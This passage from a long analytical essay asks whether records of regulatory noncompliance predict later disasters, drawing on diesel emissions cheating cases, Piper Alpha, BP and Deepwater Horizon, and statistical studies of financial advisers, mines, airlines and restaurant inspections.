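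Mack's omission, described in the Justice Department's *Notice of Proposed Agreement Regarding Alleged Non-Compliance with Consent Decree* (2008), broke an obligation that other companies did not have. So did Volvo's conduct in its first case, which concerned marine and industrial engines from a sister company, Volvo Penta, built in a Volvo factory in Sweden. In *United States v. Volvo Powertrain Corporation* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the decree covered these engines, which had valid EPA certificates. Federal officials looked into them only after a tip from Caterpillar, which was bound by a similar decree and did not want a competitor to escape its obligations. The judgment cost Volvo about $8,600 per engine, more than a hundred times the 1998 penalty per engine.

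Stricter NOx limits took effect with the 2010 model year. Detroit Diesel and Navistar tried to avoid them by starting engines in 2009, finishing them in 2010 and selling them under the older, looser standard, according to the Justice Department's *Detroit Diesel Corporation to Pay Penalty* and *Navistar Inc. to Reduce 10,000 Tons of NOx Emissions*. Navistar fought the case for six years and lost on liability. Both companies acted deliberately, but they did so openly, and the dispute was over which standard applied to the engines.

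Cummins is the best evidence that lax compliance is a lasting company trait. The Justice Department's *Notice of Proposed Agreement Regarding Alleged Non-Compliance With Consent Decree* (2006) alleges that a control meant to prevent overheating on about 11,600 engines, many of them in school buses, did not operate as Cummins had told EPA it would. In 2013 the company began supplying engines for RAM pickup trucks with software it had not disclosed. The Justice Department's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc. Agrees to…* describes software that let the engines pass standard tests but cut back emissions controls in ordinary driving, which is what the government had accused Cummins of in 1998. Cummins agreed to a penalty in principle in December 2023, and the government published the terms the next month.

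Volvo's 2026 case is harder to interpret. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's pollution regulator, says in its *Volvo Settlement Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that its engineers found inconsistencies in the company's certification papers. Volvo denied wrongdoing and said it had come forward itself, according to Transport Topics' *Volvo to Pay $196.5 Million to Settle With CARB* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true.

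Even with these two cases, the test lacks a comparison group. The seven makers were almost the entire market, so there were hardly any clean truck-engine makers to compare them with. Hino, Toyota's truck subsidiary, was not part of the 1998 settlement, yet it later agreed to pay more than $1.6 billion over about 110,000 engines from model years 2010 to 2019. Firms under a decree also had regulators and rivals watching them, so some of their extra violations may have been found only because of that scrutiny.

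### Volkswagen again

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads. The group expected the cars to meet American NOx limits, which were much stricter than European ones, and hoped to show Europe that carmakers could do it. The engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle.

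The results, published in May 2014, showed a BMW mostly within the limit. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both Volkswagens passed when CARB tested them in its laboratory.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled its cars in December 2014 for a software update. CARB tested the repaired cars and found that they still exceeded the limit on the road. CARB and EPA then refused to approve the 2016 models until the company explained the excess emissions, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a defeat device. The software detected laboratory tests partly by checking whether the steering wheel turned, since it stays still when a car runs on rollers.

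EPA put emissions from Volkswagen's smaller diesel engines at up to 40 times the limit. Its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts those from the larger engines at up to nine times. The cheating involved about 590,000 cars in the United States and around 11 million worldwide. Volkswagen's chief executive resigned, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. A separate settlement was worth up to $14.7 billion, much of it for buying back cars. By 2020 the affair had cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

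### Penalties, the test or the company?

Weak penalties are part of the explanation. A fine of $4.80 a car can't have deterred Volkswagen much. But the truck makers had paid over $1 billion in 1998, and Cummins began selling engines with defeat devices fifteen years later. Its 2024 penalty was much larger, equal to about three quarters of its $2.2 billion profit in 2022.

Fines deter only companies that expect to be caught, and the standard laboratory test could miss cheating. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin 2017), the ICCT's history of American enforcement, reports how each of the big cases came to light. Research-style testing by EPA exposed General Motors in 1995 and the truck makers in 1998, and independent road tests exposed Volkswagen. In all three cases, investigators ran the vehicles in ways the standard test did not. He and Jin also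 stress that regulators could withhold certificates. That power led to settlements in both of the largest cases, since a company that cannot sell next year's models cannot wait out a long court battle. A Mack executive complained in 1998 that EPA "held a gun to our head".

There is also evidence that company culture played a part. According to Volkswagen's guilty plea, engineers in 2006 could not meet the new American limit with a car customers would want, so they chose to cheat with software instead. Some employees objected, and a manager told those present not to get caught. In December 2015 the company's chairman said that parts of the firm had tolerated breaches of the rules. This admission closely fits the erosion view.

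Culture cannot explain why so many different companies did the same thing. American, Japanese, German and Swedish firms, under very different managers, have settled cases over emissions cheating in the past fifty years. They all faced a predictable test and had a commercial reason to beat it. Culture probably helps to explain how far Volkswagen went and how long it lied, since the company misled regulators for more than a year after the road tests. But it is a poor guide to which companies would cheat at all. When the campaign group Transport & Environment ranked Europe's newest diesels by their road emissions in 2016, Volkswagen's were among the cleanest, at about twice the limit. Some rivals that had had no such scandal were at around fifteen times the limit.

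### What road tests changed

European rules created something close to an experiment on the effect of road testing. From 2013 the rules for new heavy trucks included checks on the road with portable instruments, while diesel cars had only a laboratory test until September 2017. In January 2017 the International Council on Clean Transportation found that modern trucks emitted about 210 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, while modern diesel cars, which are many times lighter, emitted about 500, against a legal limit of 80 for the cars.

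The truck makers had poor records, yet their trucks were much cleaner on the road than cars from companies with better records. EUbusiness reports that MAN, Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF coordinated their prices and the timing of new emission technology from 1997 to 2011. *EU Hits Daimler and Others With Record $3.2 Billion Cartel Fine* (Meyer, 2016) puts Daimler's share of the fine at just over €1 billion. Daimler also owned Detroit Diesel. Trucks have more room than cars for exhaust-cleaning equipment, and their higher price absorbs its cost more easily, so the test cannot explain all of the difference in emissions.

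The change in cars is more direct evidence. From September 2017, new diesel models in Europe had to pass a road test, in which they could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx and later a smaller multiple. The German motoring club ADAC reported in 2019 that diesels approved under the new rules emitted on average 76% less NOx than those of the previous generation. All manufacturers had to make the same improvement, whether or not they had been involved in a scandal, and they did so within about three years, which was possible because the technology was already available.

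The reset view predicts this pattern, except that the trigger was a change in the chance of getting caught, not new knowledge about how harmful NOx is.

The American experience is a reason not to treat any road test as sufficient. On-road emissions limits for heavy trucks were fully in force in the United States by about 2010, yet the Cummins, Hino and Volvo cases all involve engines built after that. The limits counted only certain kinds of driving, mainly steady running at higher loads, so a maker could comply while its trucks polluted heavily the rest of the time. In September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA closed some of that gap for cars and pickup trucks by warning that it would test them in unannounced ways. Those tests uncovered Cummins's software. The software stayed in new trucks through the 2019 model year, so neither the warning nor Volkswagen's punishment led Cummins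 to remove it at once.

### Enforcement up to 2026

European penalties for the same cars were much smaller. Most of the 11 million Volkswagens were sold in Europe, where German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018. Courts have since done more than regulators. In 2020 and 2022 the European Union's highest court read the ban on defeat devices broadly, to cover software that reduced exhaust cleaning outside a band of mild temperatures. This design was common, and makers had defended it as engine protection. Since 2020 the European Commission has had the power to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 a car. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to prison.

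In the United States, enforcement has remained expensive for manufacturers that are caught, including Hino and Volvo. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Demonstrates Effective Controls for Its On-Road Heavy-Duty Vehicle Compliance Program* (2019) concluded that the agency's supervision of truck engines worked but could be improved. That assessment was generous, since Hino was still selling engines that broke the rules that year.

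Owners can also disable the controls themselves. In *Schaeffer Written Testimony* (2025), Eric Schaeffer, a former head of civil enforcement at EPA, told Congress that it takes a few minutes online to find businesses selling products that "delete" the controls. He said EPA made these products a national enforcement priority in 2019, which led to a series of civil settlements and guilty pleas.

The emissions rules are now in question. *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack* (Cooke, 2026) credits the 1998 scandal with producing the strict truck standards of the following decade. Cooke works for an advocacy group, but the industry also promotes the results. In congressional testimony, Gelb (2026) cites a trade group's figure that engines with modern exhaust treatment have contributed to a 76% fall in NOx from highway vehicles since the 2010 standards.

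That treatment depends on a fluid the driver has to keep refilling. To enforce this, trucks must lose power when the tank runs dry or the system fails. EPA has proposed to end this requirement along with other parts of its 2023 truck standards. Truckers and farmers have long complained that faulty sensors leave them stranded. In comments for a coalition of opponents, the environmental group NRDC (2026) argues that without the power cut trucks would run with "completely uncontrolled engines". That would be true only of trucks whose owners stopped buying the fluid or repairing the system, and nobody knows how many would. The trade in delete kits suggests that some would, and they would be much harder to catch than seven manufacturers.

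## Offshore oil in Britain and the United States

Diesel makers with different histories behaved alike when they faced the same test. Offshore oil allows the opposite comparison, because many companies have drilled in both British and American waters under different rules. Britain rewrote its rules after a platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. American regulators made only small changes until 2010, when a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused the largest oil spill in the country's history.

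### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform about 110 miles from Aberdeen, run by Occidental Petroleum. Like many industrial sites, it had a permit-to-work system, which was meant to keep one crew from starting a machine that another crew had taken apart. Crews needed a written permit before starting a repair, and an operator had to inspect the job before signing it off.

That is probably what happened on 6 July 1988, but it is not certain because key witnesses died and most of the equipment stayed on the seabed. One pump had two permits, one to repair it and one to test its relief valve. Workers removed the valve, ran out of time and left a metal plate loosely fitted over the opening. Their supervisor handed back the permit without telling the operators, and nobody mentioned the valve when the shift changed. When the pump in use failed that night, the operators knew only about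 the repair, so they started the pump with the missing valve. Flammable liquid escaped past the plate and exploded. In the crew quarters, 81 men waited for instructions, received none and died of smoke inhalation.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a 13-month public inquiry and found that the mistake with the permits was one of many. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's summary of the findings, *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), quotes the verdict that the permit procedure was "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded". Workers left out signatures and gas-test results, and operators signed off jobs they had not inspected. The crew was also supposed to hold an evacuation drill every week but held only 13 in one six-month period. Occidental had known since 1984 that rust was blocking the sprinklers, and a test in May 1988 found about half of them blocked in the area where the fire was later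 worst.

Some of this was clearly tolerated noncompliance. A worker had died on the platform in September 1987, partly because of a failure in the permit system. Occidental pleaded guilty over the death but did not substantially improve the system. A senior maintenance technician raised concerns about it at company headquarters early in 1988. Managers otherwise heard few complaints and took this to mean that all was well.

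The government is harder to judge. Department of Energy inspectors visited in June 1987 and June 1988, the second time a few weeks before the fire. The *Oil & Gas Journal*'s report on the inquiry quotes Cullen's view that these visits were "superficial to the point of being little use" (Vielvoye, 1990). Missing a breach is different from tolerating it, but after the guilty plea the authorities had reason to look at the permits.

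Production pressure made the lapses more dangerous. Occidental usually shut the platform for three to six weeks in summer while workers tested the relief valves. In 1988 it kept producing because demand for the oil was too high, the survivor Steve Rae told a workshop of the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body. Crews were therefore removing safety valves from a platform that was still producing, and relying on a permit system that many of them ignored.

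Of the disasters in these industries, Piper Alpha comes closest to the simplest form of the erosion view. People habitually broke a written safety rule with few consequences, and then a breach of the same rule helped to destroy the platform. But nobody recorded whether the breaches were becoming more common, so the case is clearer evidence of long-standing laxity than of decline. Occidental was also not the only company with bad permits. In 1987, fires and an explosion at BP's Grangemouth operations in Scotland killed four contractors. The official investigation, *The fires and explosion at BP Oil Grangemouth Refinery Ltd*, attributed one of the fires partly to people writing and using permits without enough awareness of the hazards. Many other sites may have had permit systems as weak as Piper Alpha's without ever having a major fire.

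### The safety case

Cullen published 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted all of them. He objected that the existing rules imposed particular solutions, many of them out of date, and encouraged companies to put compliance ahead of safety. If he was right, a clean record under those rules would have been weak evidence that a platform was safe.

His alternative was the safety case. The operator of each platform or rig has to identify how a major accident could happen there and show the regulator how it controls those hazards. It must also show that its management can keep the controls working, by setting out its objectives, the standards it will meet and how it will check them. The crew needs a refuge that will protect them while they decide whether to leave. The operator updates the case regularly and after any significant change. It audits itself, and the regulator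 examines some of the audits and makes its own inspections. The safety case reverses the burden of proof at the teleconference before *Challenger*, where engineers had to show that the shuttle was not ready.

In April 1991 the government also transferred responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land. The Department had also been responsible for developing the oilfields, a combination that *Piper Alpha* (Scott and Bunn, 2018) describes as a conflict of interest. Regulations requiring safety cases followed in 1992.

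This was a major change, but companies still had to do what their safety cases promised. In November 2003 a corroded gas line burst on BP's Forties Alpha platform and flooded it with methane. The day was windy and nothing ignited the gas. BP admitted breaking the law and paid a fine of $290,000. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the American commission's report on the 2010 blowout, includes the account of Oberon Houston, a BP engineer who was on the platform. He said BP was preparing to sell the field and was running it at minimum cost. In his experience nobody asked staff to cut corners, "but it often ends up like that".

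### Why American practice did not change

In the United States one agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and policed safety. Interior Secretary James Watt created it in 1982. By 2010 it was collecting about $13 billion a year, according to the Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010). The commission on the blowout, quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, found that MMS had had a "built-in incentive" to promote drilling since its creation.

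Eight months after Piper Alpha, a fire on the South Pass 60 platform in the Gulf killed seven workers, and an MMS task group studied the two accidents together. According to *Safety case*, a post on Bud's Offshore Energy by one of the people who wrote up the findings, the group recommended changes to the rules on disabled safety devices, shutdown valves, fuel storage, and the protection and repair of pipelines. These were sensible fixes for the parts that had failed, but they did not require a company to show that its managers could control the risk of a major accident, which was the main lesson Cullen drew.

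In the early 2000s, MMS tried to require every company to adopt a safety and environmental management system. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby, opposed the requirement and argued for voluntary practices. API also wrote many of the technical standards that MMS adopted as regulations. Industry officials told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost any operator could already meet.

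The Gulf had not had a major spill since 1979, so few Americans felt any urgency. Weaver, a legal scholar, quotes an Interior Department official as saying that the 2010 blowout challenged "40 years of generally accepted belief" in existing oversight. Congress did act after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, in the same month as the South Pass fire. But the resulting law, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, dealt mainly with spills and tankers, and may have drawn scrutiny away from offshore platforms.

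The American response counts against the reset view. Oil companies in the Gulf knew what had happened to Piper Alpha, and many of them already used safety management systems on their rigs in the North Sea and Canada. Yet their lobby opposed making these systems compulsory in the Gulf. In offshore oil, danger led to industry-wide change only where a government required it.

### BP before the blowout

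BP's accidents in the decade before 2010 are the best-known example of a record that seems to predict a disaster. The findings below come from *Changing Business as Usual*.

| Year and place | What happened | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, Grangemouth refinery, Scotland | A power failure, a burst steam pipe and a fire within two weeks | Managers did not detect worsening performance and step in early enough |
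| 2003, Forties Alpha platform, North Sea | A gas line burst but nothing ignited | BP had let pipes corrode |
| 2005, Texas City refinery, Texas | An explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170 | Deep budget cuts, equipment in disrepair and no proper response to Grangemouth |
| 2006, Prudhoe Bay pipelines, Alaska | More than 212,000 gallons of oil leaked, undetected for as long as five days | Poor maintenance and inspection |

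The accidents have much in common. BP cut spending on ageing equipment and did not apply the lessons of one accident to its other sites. In October 2000 its chief executive told staff that the company would learn from Grangemouth. After Texas City, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, concluded that BP had never systematically reviewed its refineries in response to Grangemouth.

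Some of the blame at Texas City belongs to an earlier owner. BP acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1998, after years of cost-cutting, and 23 people had died there in the 30 years before the explosion. BP ordered cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005. In 2002 it decided not to replace the outdated equipment that later caused the blast, partly because of cost and partly because an exemption in the air-pollution rules let it keep the equipment. As at NASA, one of the most important decisions was within the rules.

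### What low injury rates concealed

After Texas City, at the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP commissioned a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had confused occupational safety, which concerns slips, sprains and similar injuries, with process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances under control through sound design, maintenance and hazard analysis. Injury rates at BP's refineries were improving, and the company had taken this as a sign that process safety was also acceptable.

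Injury rates and the risk of a major accident can diverge because they have different causes. Handrails, boots and reminders to lift carefully reduce sprains, but they don't stop a pipe from corroding or repair a broken gauge. Sprains are also common enough for managers to see a trend within months, whereas a refinery can go decades between large explosions even if it is poorly maintained. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP measured and rewarded personal safety, which gave managers a reason to focus on the hazards that were easiest to count.

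In its sustainability review for 2009, BP said that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, a period that included the Texas City refinery explosion and the worst spill ever recorded on Alaska's North Slope. The Deepwater Horizon, the rig BP hired to drill its Macondo well in the Gulf, had gone seven years without an accident that made a worker miss work. In March 2010 consultants surveyed the crew for Transocean, the rig's owner. They rated the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management, but 46% of the crew members they surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

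A good record on minor matters can therefore be as misleading as a poor one. The injury figures were accurate but measured the wrong hazard, so a regulator who ranked sites by injuries would have sent inspectors away from some sites that needed them.

### Could anyone have foretold the Deepwater Horizon?

On 20 April 2010, gas and oil surged up the pipe and exploded as the crew prepared to leave the Macondo well so that another rig could later begin production. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Several decisions saved the companies time and money, and the people who made them did not fully appreciate the risks.

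The records from Texas City and Alaska gave good reason to expect that BP would be worse than its rivals at preventing major accidents, but no particular reason to expect one in the Gulf, where its recent safety record was reportedly excellent. Government figures list 79 accidents there between 1996 and 2009 in which a company lost control of a well. Five are listed under BP and five under Apache, more than under any other company, while Shell, long the leading operator in the Gulf, has one. But four of BP's five happened in 2001 and 2002. The list also omits how many wells each company drilled, so nobody can calculate accident rates from it.

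Violations in the Gulf would have revealed little about the decisions that caused the blowout, because the rules barely covered those decisions and a company could have made several of them with a clean record. No meaningful federal regulation governed how companies cemented wells or tested the cement, and no rule governed the negative-pressure test, the basic check that oil and gas cannot enter the well.

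Even if BP's record was informative about its risk, a blowout at any particular well would still have been unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary company has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a catastrophic blowout at each deepwater well, and that BP, judging by its history, is five times as likely to have one. BP's chance at any one well is still only 1 in 1,000, but its chance of at least one blowout across 100 wells is about 10%, compared with 2% for the ordinary company. Nobody could have predicted the Macondo blowout from BP's history, but that history could reasonably have led a regulator to watch all of BP's wells more closely.

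BP was also supervised more closely than most companies in 2009, though mainly at its American refineries. An independent expert monitored its response to the Baker panel and reported that it had met almost all of that year's targets but still had much to do. If the reforms at the refineries were working, they had not protected the drilling business. NASA's repairs after *Challenger* were similarly limited to the part that had failed.

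ExxonMobil is the usual counterexample. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it introduced a single safety system in 1992 for all its operations, including its contractors, and it later reported no spills from its ships between 2006 and 2009. The evidence comes mostly from the company and its chief executive. If it is accurate, one bad accident can change a whole company, which makes it harder to treat BP's record as typical of oil companies after a disaster.

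BP was not the only careless party. Nine of the eleven people killed worked for Transocean, and Halliburton had cemented another well that blew out off Australia in August 2009, although the Australian inquiry declined to criticize Halliburton. The commission concluded that the mistakes cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry. One well is limited evidence for such a broad claim, but the two contractors worked for many other oil companies.

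### The same companies in two regions

Between 2004 and 2009, workers in the American offshore industry died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. Many of the same companies operated in both regions, so their character alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The commission attributed it to differences in culture and regulation. This comparison is the best evidence in this industry that a regulator can get better conduct from a company with a poor record.

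The figures are less conclusive about the safety case. They combine Britain with other European countries and start sixteen years after Piper Alpha, so they cannot show whether British conduct improved after 1988. Many small companies in the Gulf had no European operations. Offshore deaths also include falls and other everyday accidents, which are a poor guide to the risk of explosions, given the Baker panel's finding. The figures end in 2009, so they cannot show whether the reforms after the blowout narrowed the gap.

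### The American reforms up to 2026

Within a month of the blowout, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of MMS. One new bureau would lease the seabed, another would enforce safety and environmental rules, and a separate office would collect the revenue. The Interior Department also tightened the rules on well control and blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. In September 2010 it announced that safety and environmental management systems would be compulsory, almost two decades after Britain adopted a similar approach.

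The reforms did not go as far as the British ones. Paterson, in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, notes that the disaster led to calls for something closer to a safety case, but American companies do not have to persuade the regulator that an installation is safe before they operate it. The commission had wanted an independent safety authority, but the leasing and safety bureaus both reported to the same assistant secretary. The commission also urged the industry to police itself, as nuclear utilities do through peer inspections. In 2013 former commission members found that companies had become much better at responding to spills but that the work of prevention was far from finished, according to ISHN's *Oil spill commission* (2013).

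In 2026 the Trump administration undid part of the separation. In April the Interior Department announced that it would merge the leasing and safety bureaus and promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" (Bud's Offshore Energy, *Update on the transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, 2026). Senior Democrats in Congress asked for an investigation, warning that the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the merger order on 10 July. People who had investigated the regulator around the time of the spill saw a risk to safety (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026).

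The order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, leaves revenue collection in a separate office and keeps all existing safety regulations in force. Burgum justifies it by saying that two bureaus with overlapping staff duplicated management and computer systems, and that a single agency could use its experts better. The order also attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to failures by companies, "not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS".

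The commission found that companies made the fatal mistakes, but it also called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure to protect its political autonomy. Keeping revenue separate removes one of the old conflicts of interest, but the merger brings back the one Cullen objected to in Britain, between developing oilfields and policing them.

The first months have given the critics some support. In August the Interior Department proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling, the administration's second attempt to do so (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The April promise covered the transition between agencies and did not rule out later changes to the regulations, so the proposal does not strictly break it. Also in August, the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced he was leaving for Halliburton (Patteson, 2026,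 *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Burgum's order gives the agency until July 2027 to report on what it has done to expand and modernize safety inspections.

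## What studies of many firms and people show

Some fields have better records than offshore drilling. American authorities keep disciplinary files on financial advisers, injury reports from mines and inspection scores for restaurants. Researchers can use these to count the lax organizations that came to no harm as well as those that did.

### Where a bad record predicts another

The clearest evidence that past misconduct predicts future misconduct comes from finance. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers about 1.2 million American advisers between 2005 and 2015, using a public register run by the industry's own regulator. Advisers with a past offence were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new one. Seven percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. About a third of those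 with a record had offended more than once.

A past record is a strong predictor by the standards of this subject, but most new offences come from advisers without one. If 7% of advisers have a record at any one time and they offend at five times the average rate, they account for about 35% of new offences, and advisers without a record account for the other 65%.

Firms also differ persistently. Egan and colleagues found that some keep employing offenders year after year while others remain free of them. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those with records find a new employer in the industry within a year, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. A firm's bad record may therefore last because it keeps hiring people other firms have dismissed. This supports the disposition view, though a firm's disposition would then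 depend partly on whom it hires.

The study has two limits for this question. The register includes customer disputes as well as formal discipline, and a client who knows about an old complaint may be quicker to make a new one. More importantly, an adviser who mis-sells an investment and later mis-sells another has repeated the same offence at roughly the same level of harm, so the figures can't show how advisers behave when the possible harm is greater.

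Mining comes closer, because researchers can compare minor events with later deaths. American mines report injuries to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects them. Researchers followed 24,910 mines over twelve years and adjusted for hours worked at each, since larger mines have more accidents of every kind. Mines that reported more injuries and near misses were more likely to have a fatal accident later.

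Many safety managers believe that minor and major accidents share causes, so that preventing the minor ones prevents the others. The standard objection is the Baker panel's finding that BP's injury rates were improving while its refineries became dangerous. The mining result suggests that this objection does not hold everywhere. One plausible reason is that fatal accidents in mines usually kill one person, in circumstances similar to those that injure one. Between 2000 and 2012, 87% of the fatal accidents in a similar set of mines killed a single worker. A refinery explosion has much less in common with the accidents that cause minor injuries such as sprained backs.

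The link appears only over many mines and many years. Year by year, MSHA's *At A Glance Data FY 1978-2025* has these figures for coal:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mines | 1,158 | 1,055 | 962 | 989 | 1,006 | 952 | 886 |
| Deaths | 15 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Reported injuries per 200,000 hours worked | 2.94 | 2.82 | 2.86 | 2.85 | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.73 |

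The injury rate barely changed while deaths fluctuated between 3 and 15. Nobody could have used injury reports to identify the mines where people would die. Eleven people died at 952 coal mines in 2024, so at most about 1.2% of mines had a death. Even a mine with three times the average risk would have had a better than 96% chance of having no deaths that year.

Citations, which are inspectors' written findings that a mine has broken a rule, are harder to interpret than injuries. A mine receives more citations if it is dangerous, but also if inspectors visit more often. Citations are mainly useful for studying the effects of enforcement. In 2010 MSHA warned 14 mines that they might have a pattern of violations, which would bring severe sanctions. ISHN reported that their violation rate afterwards fell by 21% and their rate of injuries that caused lost work time fell by 39%.

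Those numbers exaggerate the effect of the warning, probably by a lot. MSHA chose the 14 mines because their recent records were terrible, and such a record usually reflects both bad management and bad luck. The luck tends to even out the next year with or without a warning. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects every before-and-after comparison that starts from an organization's worst moment.

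Other research on mines handles the problem better by studying increases in inspections that came largely from the local inspection office hiring more staff, which has little to do with one mine's luck. In one group of mines, inspections rose by about 40% and accidents fell by roughly 40%. In another, a 10% rise in inspections went with a fall of about 20% in accidents. If these estimates are right, a mine's conduct depends a good deal on how closely someone is watching it now. They don't show that strictness in a mine's early years makes it safer later, which the erosion view depends on.

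### Where the record predicts nothing

Airlines are the best-known counterexample. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), the statistician Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang asked whether passengers are more likely to die on airlines that have more minor trouble. They measured danger as the chance that someone who picks a flight at random will die on it. To calculate this, they added up the share of passengers killed on each flight and divided by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2, however many people were on board.

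They compared this with each major American airline's rate of nonfatal events from January 1990 to March 1996. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was −0.10 for minor incidents alone and −0.34 for serious nonfatal accidents, so airlines with more nonfatal events were, if anything, slightly safer. Similarly, between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at the big domestic airlines, while passengers' risk of death fell by two thirds.

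The comparison covers only the largest airlines, and fatal accidents were so rare that correlations of this size could easily be luck, so they do not establish that incidents prevent crashes. From 1987 to 1996, the seven surviving national carriers of the regulated era and their defunct rivals had 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million flights. USAir did worst, with about five times the death risk of the others. Barnett and Wang calculated an 11% chance that luck alone would give one airline so large a share. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'. In the three years after 1996, USAir had no deaths on domestic flights, while American Airlines, whose record had been clean from 1987 to 1996, had a fatal accident.

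The large American airlines may have been about equally safe, since they flew similar aircraft from the same airports under the same regulator. If so, even an honest record of minor events could not have shown which were more dangerous. Barnett and Wang found a similar effect between countries. On domestic flights, airlines from rich countries had a death risk of about 1 in 8 million, compared with 1 in 500,000 for airlines from poorer countries. On routes between the two groups of countries, both had a risk of about 1 in 600,000. They concluded that where an airline flies may matter more than which airline it is. The truck makers that settled in 1998 and were caught again fit this finding as well as they fit the disposition view.

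The evidence on restaurants is more mixed. In *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease*, Jones, Pavlin and colleagues (2004) examined 167,574 inspections in Tennessee between 1993 and 2000. Restaurants with reported outbreaks of foodborne illness had the same average scores as restaurants without them.

The details suggest why. None of the twelve violations that inspectors cited most often was a critical food hazard, so much of the score reflected things unlikely to make anyone ill. It also depended on who did the inspecting, since one inspector's scores averaged 69 and another's 92. In the terms of the invented industries at the start, inspectors were mostly counting breaches of the fussy rule that careful firms also break. (Restaurants that scored below 60 improved by 16 points on average at the next visit, which is part reform and part regression to the mean.)

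Other researchers have found that inspection scores do predict outbreaks. *Inspection Score and Grading System for Food Services in Brazil*, an evaluation of a scheme for the 2014 football World Cup, relied on three earlier studies with that result. A more recent analysis, *Temporal Screening of High-Risk Food Service Inspections in New York State, 2023–2025*, starts from the premise that simple scores "do not always map cleanly onto outbreak occurrence". The findings probably differ mainly because places score restaurants differently. A score that gives most of its weight to undercooked meat and dirty hands should predict outbreaks better than one that counts every violation.

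Publishing inspection results may matter as well. *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent Restaurant-Associated Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* compares health agencies' practices and links letter grades to fewer outbreaks but numerical scores to more. It suggests, plausibly, that diners understand a letter better than a difference of a few points. But few agencies answered the survey, and the opposite results for two similar forms of grading are another reason for caution. The comparison also had to account for how hard each agency looked for outbreaks, because agencies with good complaint lines find more of them.

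### When more reports mean better conduct

That last problem affects almost every record of noncompliance. A count of reported events equals the number of events times the share reported, and careful organizations tend to report a larger share.

In a hypothetical example, one airline has 50 minor incidents per 100,000 flights and its staff report 80% of them, so its published rate is 40. A more dangerous airline has 100 incidents, but its pilots fear punishment and report 30%, so its published rate is 30. The published rates make the more dangerous airline look safer. Differences in reporting might partly explain Barnett and Wang's negative correlations and some of the doubling in reported events while flying was becoming safer.

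The gap can be much wider than that. When NIH collected the overdue gene therapy reports after Jesse Gelsinger's death, its count of serious events rose almost eighteenfold, although no more patients had been harmed. An official judging the field by its reports would have thought it very safe in August 1999 and catastrophically unsafe a few months later.

Researchers usually deal with underreporting by counting events that are hard to hide. Deaths are the best of these, which is one reason Barnett and Wang used them, but there are fewer deaths to count as an industry becomes safer. Another remedy is to check whether an inspector or the company found the breach. A company with several serious accidents on file but hardly any minor ones has probably not been recording the minor ones.

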